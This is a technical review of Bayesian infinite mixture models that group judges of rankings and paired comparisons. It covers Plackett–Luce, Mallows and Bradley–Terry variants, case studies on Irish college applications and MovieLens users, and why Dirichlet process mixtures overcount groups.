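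The prior uses Dirichlet processes at two levels. The lower level draws a list of worths, one per item, for each potential group of judges. Each item either joins an existing tier and shares its worth, or starts a new tier with a worth drawn from a gamma distribution. The upper level, with concentration parameter ψ, assigns judges to these lists. Each group has its own lower-level concentration parameter, because some groups may distinguish more items than others. If that parameter is 1, the prior expected number of tiers is 2.8 for nine items and 4.0 for thirty.

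The standard nested Dirichlet process would assign a judge to a distribution first and then draw worths for that judge. Johnson and colleagues reverse the order because a single ranking contains no information about which items are tied. It takes rankings from several judges to show that A beats B about as often as B beats A.

The weights account for unreliable judges. Each judge is either informative and ranks according to a group's worths, or uninformative and ranks at random. The analyst sets p, the prior probability that a judge is informative. In simulations, Johnson and colleagues found that random rankings led to several spurious groups when the model lacked these weights. They warn that a model with the weights may find too few groups, because it tends to classify an unusual judge as uninformative instead of starting a new group.

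A rough calculation shows how strong this tendency is. Suppose 39 judges rank every item, with ψ = 1 and p = 0.75, and one judge fits none of the existing groups. As with Mallows groups, a new group gives that judge's ranking an average probability of 1/n!, the same as random ranking, so the ranking doesn't favour either explanation. The prior probability of being uninformative is 0.25, while the prior probability of being informative and starting a new group is 0.75 × 1/39 = 0.019. The model therefore gives odds of 13 to 1 that this judge is uninformative. Several judges with the same unusual taste can still form a group, because each one's ranking makes the others' more probable.

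Johnson and colleagues applied WAND to rankings that Roskam collected in 1968 from 39 psychologists at the University of Nijmegen, who ordered nine areas of psychology by how well they suited their own work. The posterior probability was 0.43 for two groups, 0.33 for three and 0.16 for four, and almost zero for a single group, which had a prior probability of 0.20. With two groups, the average worths were:

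| Area | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 3.13 | 0.87 |
| Mathematical | 2.68 | 1.32 |
| Test construction | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Physiological | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Industrial | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Educational | 0.27 | 1.75 |
| Social | 0.22 | 1.95 |
| Clinical | 0.20 | 1.49 |
| Cultural | 0.07 | 0.94 |

Group 1 prefers the quantitative areas and group 2 mostly prefers the qualitative ones, which agrees with earlier analyses of the same rankings by other methods. Johnson and colleagues describe the two sets of preferences as almost opposite, which seems too strong because the rank correlation between the two columns is only about −0.5 and mathematical psychology is in the top half of both. The table also assumes exactly two groups, although the posterior probability of three or more is 0.57.

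Their second dataset contains rankings of the 30 teams in the 2011/12 National Basketball Association season. Six professional news agencies ranked every team, and 28 amateurs, from avid fans to people who never watched a game, named their top eight. The posterior probability that there were two groups of judges was 0.80. One group contained all the professionals, five of the six avid fans and one of the six ordinary fans. The other contained mostly less committed viewers. Both groups ranked the Heat first, but the group with the professionals had the Thunder and the Bulls next, while the other had the Lakers and the Celtics next and the Thunder eleventh. These groups plausibly differ in knowledge more than in taste. The model represents both kinds of difference in the same way, so telling them apart requires outside information about the judges.

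The first group had 8.9 tiers of teams on average and the second had 4.6. Johnson and colleagues take this to show that better-informed judges can distinguish more teams. They may well be right, but all six complete rankings came from the first group. Judges who name only eight teams don't show how they would order the other 22, so the second group would probably have had fewer tiers regardless of what its members knew.

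### Newer models

WAND has had few direct successors. Johnson and colleagues planned an infinite mixture of Extended Plackett–Luce models, in which judges can fill the places in any order, for example by choosing their favourite, then their least favourite, and then the rest. *On Bayesian inference for the Extended Plackett-Luce model* (2020) shows that this is hard because even a single such model has a posterior with several peaks far apart in the space of filling orders, and a sampler easily gets stuck at one of them.

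Other recent work, such as *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2023) and *MoPLEx* (2026), uses a fixed number of Plackett–Luce groups. *MoPLEx* does so to train language models. Zuccato and colleagues' recent mixture is infinite, but its groups are Mallows models.

The closest recent relative of WAND infers the number of groups but assumes that it is finite. Santi, Friel and Vitelli (2026), in *Bayesian Plackett–Luce latent block models for ranked data*, replace the Dirichlet process with a prior by Gnedin (2010). If N judges occupy C groups, with N_c judges in group c, the next judge

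- joins group c with probability (N_c + 1)(N − C + γ)/(N(N + γ));
- starts a new group with probability C(C − γ)/(N(N + γ)).

The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, is the prior probability that the whole population forms a single group. With γ = 0.5 and nine judges in groups of six and three, the tenth judge joins the six with probability 0.61, joins the three with probability 0.35 and starts a new group with probability 0.04. A Dirichlet process with ψ = 1 gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With two groups, as the number of judges N grows, the probability of a third falls in proportion to 1/N² under the Gnedin prior but only as 1/N under the Dirichlet process. The number of groups under the Gnedin prior therefore eventually stops growing, although the prior allows it to be very large.

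Items also form blocks whose members share a worth. In WAND each group of judges has its own tiers, but here all groups of judges use the same blocks and differ only in the worths they give them. This makes the groups of judges easy to compare, but the model fits badly if one group distinguishes items that another treats as equal.

To test the model, Santi and colleagues simulated 120 judges in three groups and 160 items in four blocks, and ran the sampler twice on each dataset from different starting points. When neighbouring groups and blocks differed in worth by a factor of about 3, the two runs agreed on the numbers of groups and blocks in 31 of 32 datasets. When the factor was about 1.6, the runs agreed in 1 of 16 datasets if judges named only their top 16 items, and in 9 of 16 if they named their top 64. The paper's accuracy figures cover only datasets on which the runs agreed, so they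 probably overstate accuracy in the harder cases.

The real data were 2,617 tumour samples, each treated as a judge ranking its 500 most active genes out of 1,247. The model found 19 or 20 groups of samples, mostly matching the tissue where the cancer began, and about 259 blocks of genes. The same model without blocks found 12 groups, and an earlier analysis with Mallows groups had found 16. One likely reason the model finds more groups with blocks than without is that each extra group needs about 259 new worths instead of 1,247, so weaker evidence is enough to justify it.

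## Infinite mixtures for paired comparisons

Judges often compare items two at a time instead of ranking a list. Neither of the infinite mixtures above suits such data well. The Mallows mixture of Zuccato and colleagues accepts paired comparisons, but only from judges who never contradict themselves. The Plackett–Luce mixture of Caron and colleagues assumes that judges choose from all the remaining items, not from two chosen for them. A Bradley–Terry model has neither problem. It treats each comparison as a separate noisy event, so a judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This cycle has probability 1/8 if the three items have equal worth. The obvious approach is to put a Bradley–Terry model inside each group of an infinite mixture.

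### Three kinds of clustered Bradley–Terry model

Papers call Bradley–Terry models "clustered" or "nonparametric" for different reasons, and only some of these models group judges. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) groups users into types, with one list of scores shared by all users of a type. Each user compares only a few pairs, perhaps 5 of the 45 possible among ten items, so clustering users on their raw answers is unreliable. The paper instead clusters them on their net wins, the number of wins minus losses for each item, which gives only ten numbers per user. These clusters would also be sensible starting groups for a sampler. The number of types is finite, as it is in the Bradley–Terry mixtures that Vigneau and colleagues fitted by expectation-maximization in 1999, according to *Latent Preference Bandits* (2025).

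Other models group items. Santi and Friel (2025), in *The Bradley-Terry Stochastic Block Model*, divide tennis players into blocks of equal strength. They infer the number of blocks with the Gnedin prior and find that the top men formed three or four blocks in most seasons between 2000 and 2022. The model does not include judges, so applying it to judges' choices could hide their disagreements. If half the judges prefer A to B and the other half prefer B to A, each item wins half the comparisons, and the model would tend to put A and B in the same block. Santi and Friel's review describes the 2015 mixture as a way of grouping items, although it groups users.

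Le Corff, Lerasle and Vernet (2018), in *A Bayesian nonparametric approach for generalized Bradley-Terry models in random environment*, aim to predict a championship after only a few matches. At that stage the results often fail Hunter's condition for finite estimates of the teams' strengths. They therefore estimate the distribution from which the strengths come. Its prior is a Dirichlet process mixture of normal distributions, which can take almost any shape. They do not group judges or items. An estimate with two peaks would suggest that the league contains strong teams and weak teams, but not be evidence of two kinds of judge.

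### No published model has quite this form

No one appears to have published an infinite mixture of Bradley–Terry models over judges, with a worth for each item in each group. Santi and Friel's review of clustered Bradley–Terry models does not include one, although several papers come close.

*Modeling Preferences* (2023) uses a Bradley–Terry type of model in each group, for paired comparisons and longer rankings, and combines these with numerical ratings from the same judges. But its prior is a mixture of finite mixtures, which treats the number of groups as unknown but finite. *Bayesian Analysis of Rank Data with Covariates and Heterogeneous Rankers* (2016) uses an infinite mixture, with a Dirichlet process prior over judges. Each group's score for an item is the sum of an item effect and a weighted sum of the item's features, and a judge ranks the items by sorting noisy scores. Because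 the noise is normal, the groups do not follow a Bradley–Terry model. The mixture also assumes that all judges are equally reliable, and the paper handles unreliable judges in a separate model.

*A Sparse Nonparametric Hierarchical Bayesian Approach Towards Inductive Transfer for Preference Modeling* (Chatzis and Demiris, 2012) also uses a Dirichlet process over people, and tests the model on music recommendation. In its model, members of a group have similar but not identical preferences, whereas in the mixtures described so far they share every parameter.

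Work on consumer choice is another near match. A logit choice between two options is a Bradley–Terry comparison in which the options' features determine their worths. *A Dirichlet Process Mixture Model of Discrete Choice* therefore arguably covers the feature version below as a special case. The gap in the literature doesn't seem to be due to a technical obstacle, because all the necessary components exist.

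### A worth for each item

In the simplest version, each group has its own Bradley–Terry worths, with independent gamma priors of shape a and rate b, and the judges' groups have a Dirichlet process prior. The analyst knows which items the judges compared, so the groups can have independent worths without the collapse that an unlimited set of items causes.

The sampler can update a group's worths using the race from the previous section, with Caron and Doucet's simplification of making a single draw for all comparisons of the same pair. If the group's judges compared items i and j n_ij times, the pair's total waiting time has a gamma distribution with shape n_ij and rate w_i + w_j. The worths then have the same gamma updates as before, except that the number of times an item wins replaces the number of lists that include it.

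For example, if A and B have current worths of 2 and 1, A has won 7 of their 10 comparisons, and a = b = 1, then the waiting time averages 10/3 = 3.33. If the sampler draws that value and there are no other items, the new worths average 8/4.33 = 1.85 for A and 4/4.33 = 0.92 for B. The sampler would need no more draws for a thousand comparisons of A and B than for ten comparisons.

The sampler then reassigns the judges one at a time, weighting the groups as in a Mallows mixture. The weight of a new group again depends on the probability of the judge's choices, averaged over the base distribution. If no two of the judge's comparisons share an item, each choice contributes a factor of 0.5 to this average, because the pairs are independent and either item in a pair is equally likely to have the higher worth.

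Now take groups of 60 and 39 judges, with ψ = 1, and a hundredth judge whose choices each have probability 0.2 under the group of 60 and 0.3 under the group of 39. After M comparisons with no items in common, the three weights are 60 × 0.2^M, 39 × 0.3^M and 1 × 0.5^M. The judge's group probabilities are:

| Comparisons | Group of 60 | Group of 39 | New group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
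| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

After five comparisons, the judge will probably join the group of 39, even though its members would usually have made the opposite choices. Each such choice multiplies the odds of a new group over the group of 39 by 0.5/0.3 = 1.67, so a new group becomes the more likely of the two only after eight choices. The concentration parameter ψ matters most when judges have made few comparisons. Raising it to 5 would increase the probability of a new group from 0.22 to 0.58 after five comparisons, but only from 0.81 to 0.95 after ten.

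This judge is unusually easy to recognise because every choice goes against both groups. A judge who answers at random is harder to separate from the group of 39. If members of that group choose the more popular item in each pair with probability 0.7, and a random judge chooses it half the time, each comparison multiplies the odds of a new group by only about 1.09 on average. It therefore takes about 42 comparisons to outweigh the group's size.

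Suppose the original judge starts a new group after ten comparisons, and a second judge gives the same answers to the same questions. With a = 1, one choice of A over B raises the new group's probability of choosing A from 1/2 to 2/3. The new group therefore has weight (2/3)^10 = 0.017 for the second judge, while all the other options together have a weight of about 0.001. The second judge joins the new group with probability 0.93. But if the second judge had compared ten pairs of other items, each choice would have had probability 0.5 in the new group, however similar the two judges' tastes, because the original judge's answers give no information about those pairs.

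When a judge's comparisons share items, their average probability in a new group is no longer a product of halves. With a = 1, a judge in a new group chooses A over both B and C with probability 0.29, not 0.25, because choosing A over one item is evidence that A has a high worth, which makes the other choice more likely. The average has no convenient formula for longer sets of overlapping comparisons, so a standard solution is to draw several lists of worths from the base distribution, treat each as a candidate group, and divide ψ equally among them.

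### Worths that depend on features

A separate worth for each item is of little use when items rarely recur. Two annotators of a language model, for instance, may never see the same response. The feature version describes each item i by a list of numbers x_i and gives group c a list of weights β_c. The item's reward is the weighted sum β_c · x_i, and

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−β_c · (x_i − x_j))).

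The last layer of a typical reward model has this form. The rest of the network converts a response into a list of numbers, and the last layer takes their weighted sum. Judges who have compared entirely different items can now be recognised as belonging to the same group, provided their comparisons involve some of the same features.

The simple gamma updates don't work with features, because they require each worth to appear by itself, in a term w^n × exp(−wT). With features, the worth is exp(β_c · x_i), so the same β_c appears in every item's term, and the product of these terms is not a standard distribution for β_c. A normal prior is not conjugate, because multiplying it by logistic functions gives a posterior that is not normal.

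### Pólya-gamma variables

Polson, Scott and Windle restored simple updates in *Bayesian inference for logistic models using Polya-Gamma latent variables* (2012). Let η be the amount by which the winner's reward exceeds the loser's, which is negative if the judge chose the item with the lower reward. For a single comparison, their identity becomes

1/(1 + exp(−η)) = 1/2 × exp(η/2) × average of exp(−ωη²/2),

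where the average is over a random positive number ω with a Pólya-gamma distribution, written PG(1, 0). For a fixed ω, the right-hand side is proportional to exp(η/2 − ωη²/2), which has the shape of a normal density in η. Since η is a weighted sum of the entries of β_c, a normal prior for β_c then gives a normal posterior. The sampler therefore treats ω as one more unknown for each comparison, just as the race sampler treats the waiting times.

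Let d_m be the winner's features minus the loser's in the group's comparison m, and let the prior for β_c be normal with mean zero and covariance B. *Fast Bayesian inference for large occupancy data sets, using the Polya-Gamma scheme* (2021) writes out the two steps for logistic regression in general. For a group of judges, they are:

- draw each ω_m from PG(1, β_c · d_m);
- draw β_c from a normal distribution with covariance V = (B⁻¹ + sum of ω_m d_m d_mᵀ)⁻¹ and mean V × (half the sum of the d_m).

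Suppose length is the only feature, one response in each pair is one unit longer, and a group's judges chose the longer response in 8 of 10 comparisons. Half the sum of the d_m is (8 − 2)/2 = 3. If B = 1 and β_c is currently 0, each ω_m averages 1/4. If all ten equal this average, V = 1/(1 + 2.5) = 0.29, and the new β_c has mean 3V = 0.86 and standard deviation 0.53. At a weight of 0.86, judges choose the longer response 70% of the time, between the prior's 50% and the observed 80%.

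Each ω_m controls how much its comparison narrows the distribution of β_c. It averages 0.25 when the two rewards are equal and 0.12 when they differ by 4, because a comparison with a nearly certain result reveals less about the exact difference. Each ω_m is an infinite weighted sum of gamma variables, but software can draw it efficiently. *Bayesian Latent Class Regression and Variable Selection* (2025) points to the R package BayesLogit for this.

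Polson and colleagues report that their method was nearly as efficient as a carefully tuned Metropolis sampler in simple models with abundant data, and the most efficient in virtually all other cases. The 2021 paper on occupancy data describes a gain of orders of magnitude over standard Metropolis samplers, presumably because those samplers are less well tuned. The method seems well suited to infinite mixtures, since a group's members change at every iteration and a proposal tuned to the old members may not work well for the new ones.

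Using many features still takes a lot of computation. With 4,096 features and 10,000 comparisons, adding up the terms in V takes roughly 170 billion multiplications per iteration. With 50 features it takes 25 million, so it would make sense to compress a reward model's features before fitting the mixture.

Pólya-gamma variables do not simplify the weight of a new group, which is still an average over all possible β_c. The features can change that weight considerably. Suppose the hundredth judge in the earlier example chose the longer response every time, and length was the only difference within each pair. If the base distribution makes a group's probability of choosing the longer response uniform between 0 and 1, M such choices have an average probability of 1/(M + 1). For five choices, this average is 1/6 instead of 1/32, which raises the probability of a new group from 0.22 to 0.59. A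 judge with a consistent, unusual taste therefore starts a group sooner in the version with features.

The size of this effect depends on the prior covariance B. If B is very small, every choice again has probability close to 0.5 in a new group. If B is very large, any number of consistent choices has a total probability close to 0.5, but a single inconsistent choice makes a new group very unlikely. An analyst checking how the prior affects the number of groups should therefore vary B as well as ψ.

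### Preference functions drawn from Gaussian processes

*Learning Community-Based Preferences via Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Abbasnejad, Sanner and colleagues, 2013) uses a Dirichlet process to group judges and a Gaussian process to model each group's rewards. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which items with similar features tend to have similar rewards. With this model, a group can prefer medium-sized engines to both small and large ones, which a linear reward can't represent unless the analyst adds a feature for it. The noise in each comparison is normal instead of logistic, so the model is not quite a Bradley–Terry mixture.

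*Scalable Loss-calibrated Bayesian Decision Theory and Preference Learning* (Abbasnejad, 2017) gives the full algorithm. For each group, the algorithm approximates the posterior distribution of the rewards with a normal distribution and adjusts how quickly rewards change with each feature. The approximation uses expectation propagation, which refines the contribution of one comparison at a time. The algorithm then draws each judge's group, using weights that average the probability of the judge's answers over the group's possible rewards instead of using a single random draw of them.

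The published formula for this last step counts a judge's own answers twice in favour of staying in the current group, because the group's posterior distribution already includes them. Consider a group of two judges who both chose A over B, with a uniform prior for the probability of choosing A. The formula in effect gives either judge's choice a probability of 3/4, but leaving out that judge's answer gives 2/3. Over ten such comparisons, the error multiplies the weight of the current group by about 3. The effect is weaker in larger groups, so it could keep small, doubtful groups in the model.

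Abbasnejad compared the mixture with a single Gaussian process that gives each judge separate rewards and links judges with similar characteristics. Both methods trained on 60% of each judge's comparisons and predicted the rest:

| Data | Groups found | Accuracy, mixture | Accuracy, single process | Time, mixture | Time, single process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 4 | 100% | 95.2% | 0.04 s | 0.05 s |
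| Sushi | 8 | 62.0% | 62.1% | 0.09 s | 2.10 s |
| Cars | 7 | 64.2% | 64.0% | 0.10 s | 0.89 s |

On the real data, grouping the judges made the method 9 to 23 times faster but no more accurate. The comparison does not include a model that ignores differences between judges, so we can't tell whether the groups improved the predictions. On the synthetic data, the method found the correct number of groups, four, but this is weak evidence because those judges made no errors.

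The car data came from an online survey in which 60 people each compared all 45 pairs of ten cars. Two of the seven groups have the same favourite engine size, transmission and fuel type, and differ only in whether they prefer sedans or SUVs. These two may be real groups, but Abbasnejad set the concentration parameter ψ by hand, and a different value might well have given a different number of groups. The distribution of the number of groups was also taken from the last iteration, which was only the 36th for the cars and the 15th for the sushi. Runs this short do little to remove the effect of an unlucky starting point.

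### Reversible jumps between numbers of types

Azari Soufiani, Diao and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Random Utility Models with Multiple Types*, infer the number of groups without a Dirichlet process. They model rankings, of which a paired comparison is the shortest case. A judge s of type c assigns item i the utility

δ_i + x_s · W_c · z_i + noise,

where x_s lists the judge's characteristics, such as age, and z_i lists the item's features, such as price. The matrix W_c determines how the two interact, and δ_i is the general appeal of the item, which is the same for every type. Members of a type do not all have the same taste. In one type, older judges might care more about price than younger ones, while in another they might care less. If x_s is simply the number 1 for everyone, the members of a type share one list of feature weights, as in the feature version above, although the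 noise here is usually normal.

Their sampler uses reversible jumps, which are accept-or-reject moves between models with different numbers of parameters, with an acceptance probability that corrects for the difference. At each step, the sampler proposes to give a randomly chosen judge a separate type, to merge two types, or to move a judge from one type to another. When it proposes a new type, it draws a random vector and creates two sets of parameters by adding the vector to the old type's parameters and subtracting it from them. This also shifts the parameters of the judges who stay behind. If there are many of these judges and the model already fits them well, the sampler will probably reject most such proposals. The Dirichlet process samplers described earlier do not have this problem, since a judge can leave a group without changing the group's parameters.

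Azari Soufiani and colleagues report that 50 draws took about a minute with 200 judges and ten items. At that rate, 20,000 draws would have taken nearly seven hours. They also prove that rankings identify the types when the judges' characteristics vary continuously, but the theorem as stated overlooks the case of equal-sized types with opposite weights choosing between two equally appealing items.

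The prior for the number of types is geometric, so each additional type multiplies the prior probability by the same factor. In the simulations with three judge characteristics and three item features, that factor was e^−27, or about 1 in 500 billion. Each extra type in those simulations adds nine weights and one share. With 200 judges, the Bayesian information criterion would require the log-likelihood to rise by 26.5 to justify adding them. The prior is therefore about as strict as that criterion, and a type with only a few members is about as hard to detect under either.

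## Judging the number of groups a model reports

An infinite mixture produces a posterior distribution for the number of groups, which depends on the prior, the ranking model inside each group and whether very small groups count, as well as on the data. Four papers have fitted mixtures to the same Irish college applications, so their results can be compared to see how much these choices matter.

### One dataset, four analyses

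In 2000, 53,757 people applied to Irish colleges, each listing up to ten of 533 courses in order of preference. One applicant described by Caron and colleagues apparently chose by subject, listing medicine in Dublin, Galway and Cork, followed mostly by other health courses. Another apparently chose by place, listing primary teaching first and then law, European studies, French and arts, all at colleges within about 100 km of one another.

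Gormley and Murphy fitted Plackett–Luce groups by expectation-maximization and chose the number of groups with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). *Preferences in college applications*, by Ali, Murphy and colleagues, reports that this gave around 20 groups. Meilă and Chen used generalized Mallows groups and fixed ψ at 100 to get a fine grouping. Ali and colleagues later ran the same sampler with the same ψ, starting with every applicant in a separate group. Caron and colleagues estimated ψ in their sampler, and its posterior range was 2 to 5.

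| Analysis | Model in each group | What set the number | Groups in total | Larger groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gormley and Murphy | Plackett–Luce | BIC | around 20 | – |
| Meilă and Chen | Generalized Mallows | ψ = 100 | 177 in one run | 23 to 27 with at least 1% of applicants |
| Ali and colleagues | Generalized Mallows | ψ = 100 | 150 to 250 | 33 with at least 9 applicants |
| Caron and colleagues | Plackett–Luce | estimated ψ | around 35 | 26 with more than 10 applicants |

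The totals range from 20 to 250, but nearly all of the difference comes from tiny groups. Of the 177 groups in Meilă and Chen's run, 114 contained a single applicant and 27 held at least 1% of applicants. Ali and colleagues' 20 largest groups had at least 850 members each and together held 92% of the applicants. Caron and colleagues found 25 groups with at least 1,225 members each, and the next largest had 47.

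Even within one analysis, the number of groups depends on what we count. The 26 groups that Caron and colleagues list contain 53,580 applicants. The other 177 must be in groups of ten or fewer, which adds at least 18 groups and brings their chosen grouping to at least 44. The same fit could be described as having 25, 26, 35 or 44 groups.

The number of large groups seems to come mainly from the data. Under a Dirichlet process prior with ψ = 3.5, the middle of the range that Caron and colleagues report, we would expect only about 10 groups with at least 1% of the applicants, but they found 25. With ψ = 100, though, we would expect about 22, close to the 23 to 27 that Meilă and Chen found. The shares also differ from the prior. Under the prior, groups with a share above x hold (1 − x)^ψ of the applicants on average, so with ψ = 100 the groups above 1% should hold only 37%.

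The total number of groups depends much more on the prior. Under the prior, the expected number of groups among 53,757 applicants is 629 when ψ = 100 and 21 to 47 when ψ is between 2 and 5. Estimating ψ doesn't provide independent evidence about the total, because the sampler estimates ψ from the number of groups in the current draw.

### What happened to the small groups

BIC is severely biased against small groups in these data, as Caron and colleagues point out. With 533 courses, an extra Plackett–Luce group must raise the log-likelihood by about 2,900 to improve the BIC. Predicting a ten-course list perfectly, rather than at random, raises it by only 63. If the existing groups fit the new group's members no worse than chance, BIC would therefore reject a new group of fewer than 47 people even if it fitted them perfectly.

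Their own mixture has no such penalty, yet it produced hardly any small groups that make sense. The group of 47 is labelled "Mixed", and its entropy is 0.96 on a scale where 1 means that every course is equally likely. It seems to collect applicants who fit no other group. One likely reason for the lack of sensible small groups is that the sampler gives new groups random worths.

The Mallows sampler did better here. The smallest of the 33 groups that Ali and colleagues kept has nine members, all of whom applied for two or three of the available degrees in home economics teaching. Another has 119 members who mostly wanted an evening arts degree in Dublin. Both groups are believable, and no method with a large penalty would report them. But the same fit also has 131 groups of one to four members, and we can't tell from size alone which small groups are real.

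Small groups can also affect how closely the members of large groups agree. In the infinite mixture of Ali and colleagues, all the precisions for the first five ranks in the 20 largest groups were above 0.6, and most were above 1. When they fitted 20 generalized Mallows groups by expectation-maximization, most precisions were around 0.07. At a precision of 1, members put the consensus favourite first 63% of the time, compared with 7% at 0.07.

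Expectation-maximization may have stopped at a poor local maximum, but a few misplaced applicants could have the same effect. In a group with θ = 1, members pass over 0.58 courses on average when making their first choice. An applicant who chose at random would pass over 266. If 5% of the members chose at random, the average would rise to 13.9 and the best-fitting precision would fall to 0.07. Spare groups can improve the fit by holding these applicants, even if nobody should interpret those groups.

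### Which groups recur

The groups in all four analyses follow subject and place. Both Mallows fits split business into Dublin and the rest of the country. Meilă and Chen find the same split in computing, as do Caron and colleagues and, earlier, Gormley and Murphy. Ali and colleagues and Caron and colleagues both find a group defined by colleges in Cork, though its members chose very different subjects. The groups also reflect something about the applicants beyond their lists. Gender was not used in the fitting, but 85% of the engineering group outside Dublin were men, compared with 13% of the arts and social science group.

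The exact boundaries are less stable. Caron and colleagues report four business groups, three of them centred on Dublin or on particular business subjects there. The ten most popular courses in their group for computing in Dublin are all computing courses. Meilă and Chen's group of the same name has three engineering courses in its top ten, and Ali and colleagues' largest group combines computer science with engineering. These last two groups may be similar despite their different labels.

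The analyses also disagree on whether applicants chase prestigious courses, the question that made the data interesting in Ireland. Each course has a points requirement, the exam score needed for entry, which people often take as a measure of prestige. Gormley and Murphy found evidence of a race for high-points courses. Caron and colleagues reasoned that such a race should produce a group that wants both medicine and law, but they found separate groups for the two. Ali and colleagues found some groups with a mixture of high-points courses. The points requirement fell steadily from first choice to last when they pooled all the applicants, but it did so in almost none of the groups.

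I trust the broad division by subject and place, which remains when both the model and the prior change. The evidence on prestige is weaker because it depends on where the boundaries between groups fall in a particular fit.

### Simulations with three true groups

Nobody knows the true number of groups in the Irish data. Zuccato and colleagues tested DPM3, their infinite Mallows mixture, on simulated judges with known groups. Each dataset had 30 items and 100 judges, split into groups of 50, 25 and 25. The second group's consensus ranking reversed the first, and the third swapped its two halves. In 30 datasets, judges named about eight favourites each. In another 30, they compared about 30 of the 435 possible pairs.

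The rival was a finite Mallows mixture, with K chosen by the elbow rule:

| Data | DPM3 correct | Elbow correct | Elbow wrong | No clear elbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 8 | 28 of 30 (93%) | 17 (57%) | 7 | 6 |
| Paired comparisons | 26 of 30 (87%) | 10 (33%) | 11 | 9 |

This is clearly better than the elbow rule, but the elbow rule is a weak baseline because it failed to produce a number of groups in a quarter of the datasets. BIC would have been a more demanding comparison, since it did well with up to three groups in Mollica and Tardella's simulations.

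The prior also helped. Zuccato and colleagues fixed ψ at 0.025, which implies about 1.1 groups among 100 judges before seeing any data. The prior probability is 88% for one group, 0.7% for three and 0.03% for four, so the data had to provide strong evidence for the second and third groups, and they evidently did. But the prior made four groups 26 times less probable than three, whereas ψ = 1 would have made four 1.5 times more probable than three. We can't tell from these tests how often DPM3 would have been right with a less favourable ψ.

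Finding the right number of groups did not improve the grouping itself. Zuccato and colleagues compared each estimated grouping with the true one using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. On paired comparisons, DPM3 averaged 0.792 and a finite mixture with K set to 3 averaged 0.791. On top-8 rankings, the averages were 0.853 and 0.850. The two methods placed about three judges in 100 differently.

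These averages cover only the datasets in which DPM3 found three groups. They show that it loses nothing when it gets the number right, but they leave out the six datasets in which a wrong number could have made the results worse. In at least one of those six, it merged two true groups, which is the kind of error we would expect from such a small ψ.

### Two groups of film viewers

Zuccato and colleagues also analysed 206 users of the MovieLens website and 50 films. They removed one rating per user and measured the probability each model gave to the correct order of two films that the user had rated differently. DPM3 had two groups in about 98% of its draws. In the elbow plot, two, six and eight groups all looked reasonable.

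DPM3 and a finite mixture with two groups both gave the correct order an average probability of 0.68. Both models had two groups, so this comparison doesn't test whether two is the right number. It also doesn't show that grouping helps, because neither model was compared with one that had a single group or six groups.

The 98% makes the choice of two groups look more automatic than it was. The method Zuccato and colleagues had used to turn the co-clustering matrix into a grouping did not find a meaningful split into two, so they tried two standard clustering methods, one of which relied on an elbow plot. These two methods placed 8 of the 206 users differently.

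The two groups differ in age and sex, data the model was not given. One has an average age of 32 and is about 30% female, while the other has an average age of 26 and is about 12% female. This is good evidence of a real difference in taste between the two halves of the sample, but weaker evidence for two distinct groups, because cutting a gradual range of tastes in half would produce similar contrasts.

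### Why a Dirichlet process keeps adding small groups

Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, prove that adding more judges does not make a Dirichlet process mixture with fixed ψ converge on the true number of groups. If the data come from a finite number of groups, the posterior probability of that number does not approach 1, however much data we collect. They were concerned about biologists who use these mixtures to count animal populations. In their simulation with four true groups, a typical draw had four large groups and two tiny extra ones.

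A short calculation shows where the tiny groups come from. Suppose that all N judges belong to one group, and consider putting one of them, s, in a separate group. Relative to leaving everyone together, the new arrangement has weight

ψ/(N − 1) × P(R_s)/P(R_s | group),

where, as before, P(R_s) is 1/n! for a full ranking of n items. In the earlier example of a Mallows group with three items and θ = 1, the ratio of probabilities is 0.34 for a judge who matches the consensus and 6.9 for one who reverses it.

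The ratio averages exactly 1 over the group's members. Each ranking R occurs with frequency P(R | group), and multiplying this by the ratio, (1/n!)/P(R | group), leaves 1/n!, which sums to 1 over the n! rankings. Most members' rankings are a little less probable in a separate group, but the few unusual rankings are much more probable there.

There are N judges who could be the one to leave. Each has a prior weight of ψ/(N − 1), so all the arrangements with one judge split off have a total weight of about ψ. Adding judges makes each split less probable but provides more judges to split off, and the two effects cancel. The probability of exactly one group can therefore never rise above about 1/(1 + ψ) for long. The same reasoning works for several true groups, and gives this approximate ceiling on the probability of the correct number:

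| ψ | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 0.025 | 98% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3.5 | 22% |
| 100 | 1% |

A large sample should therefore also contain about ψ single-judge groups, even if no judge has unusual tastes. Meilă and Chen set ψ = 100 and found 114 groups with one applicant, so we don't need to assume that any of those 114 applicants belonged to a rare type.

Miller and Harrison's theorem covers Plackett–Luce groups with a fixed list of items, because every ranking is possible in every group and the worths have a continuous prior. The theorem as stated for discrete data doesn't quite cover Mallows groups, because their consensus rankings don't have a continuous prior. But the calculation above doesn't use that condition, so Mallows groups should have the same problem.

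The theorem concerns only the number of groups. Miller and Harrison cite a result of Nguyen (2013) that the estimated distribution of group parameters, weighted by the groups' shares, converges to the true distribution under suitable conditions. Extra groups can remain in the posterior because their shares shrink towards zero. An infinite mixture may therefore describe the large groups correctly and still report the wrong number of groups.

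### Two ways to make the count settle

One remedy is to put a prior on ψ, as Caron and colleagues did. Miller and Harrison conjectured that the number of groups might still fail to converge. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ascolani and colleagues later proved that it does converge for Dirichlet process mixtures under mild assumptions.

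The reason is that a large sample with few groups is evidence for a small ψ, and a smaller ψ leads to fewer spurious single-judge groups. With a flat prior on ψ and three groups, the posterior mean of ψ is roughly 3/(log N + 0.6), which falls only from about 0.4 with 1,000 judges to 0.2 with a million. By the same approximation as before, the probability of three groups is still at most about 83% with a million judges. Estimating ψ is sensible, but no dataset of rankings is large enough for the theorem to guarantee much in practice.

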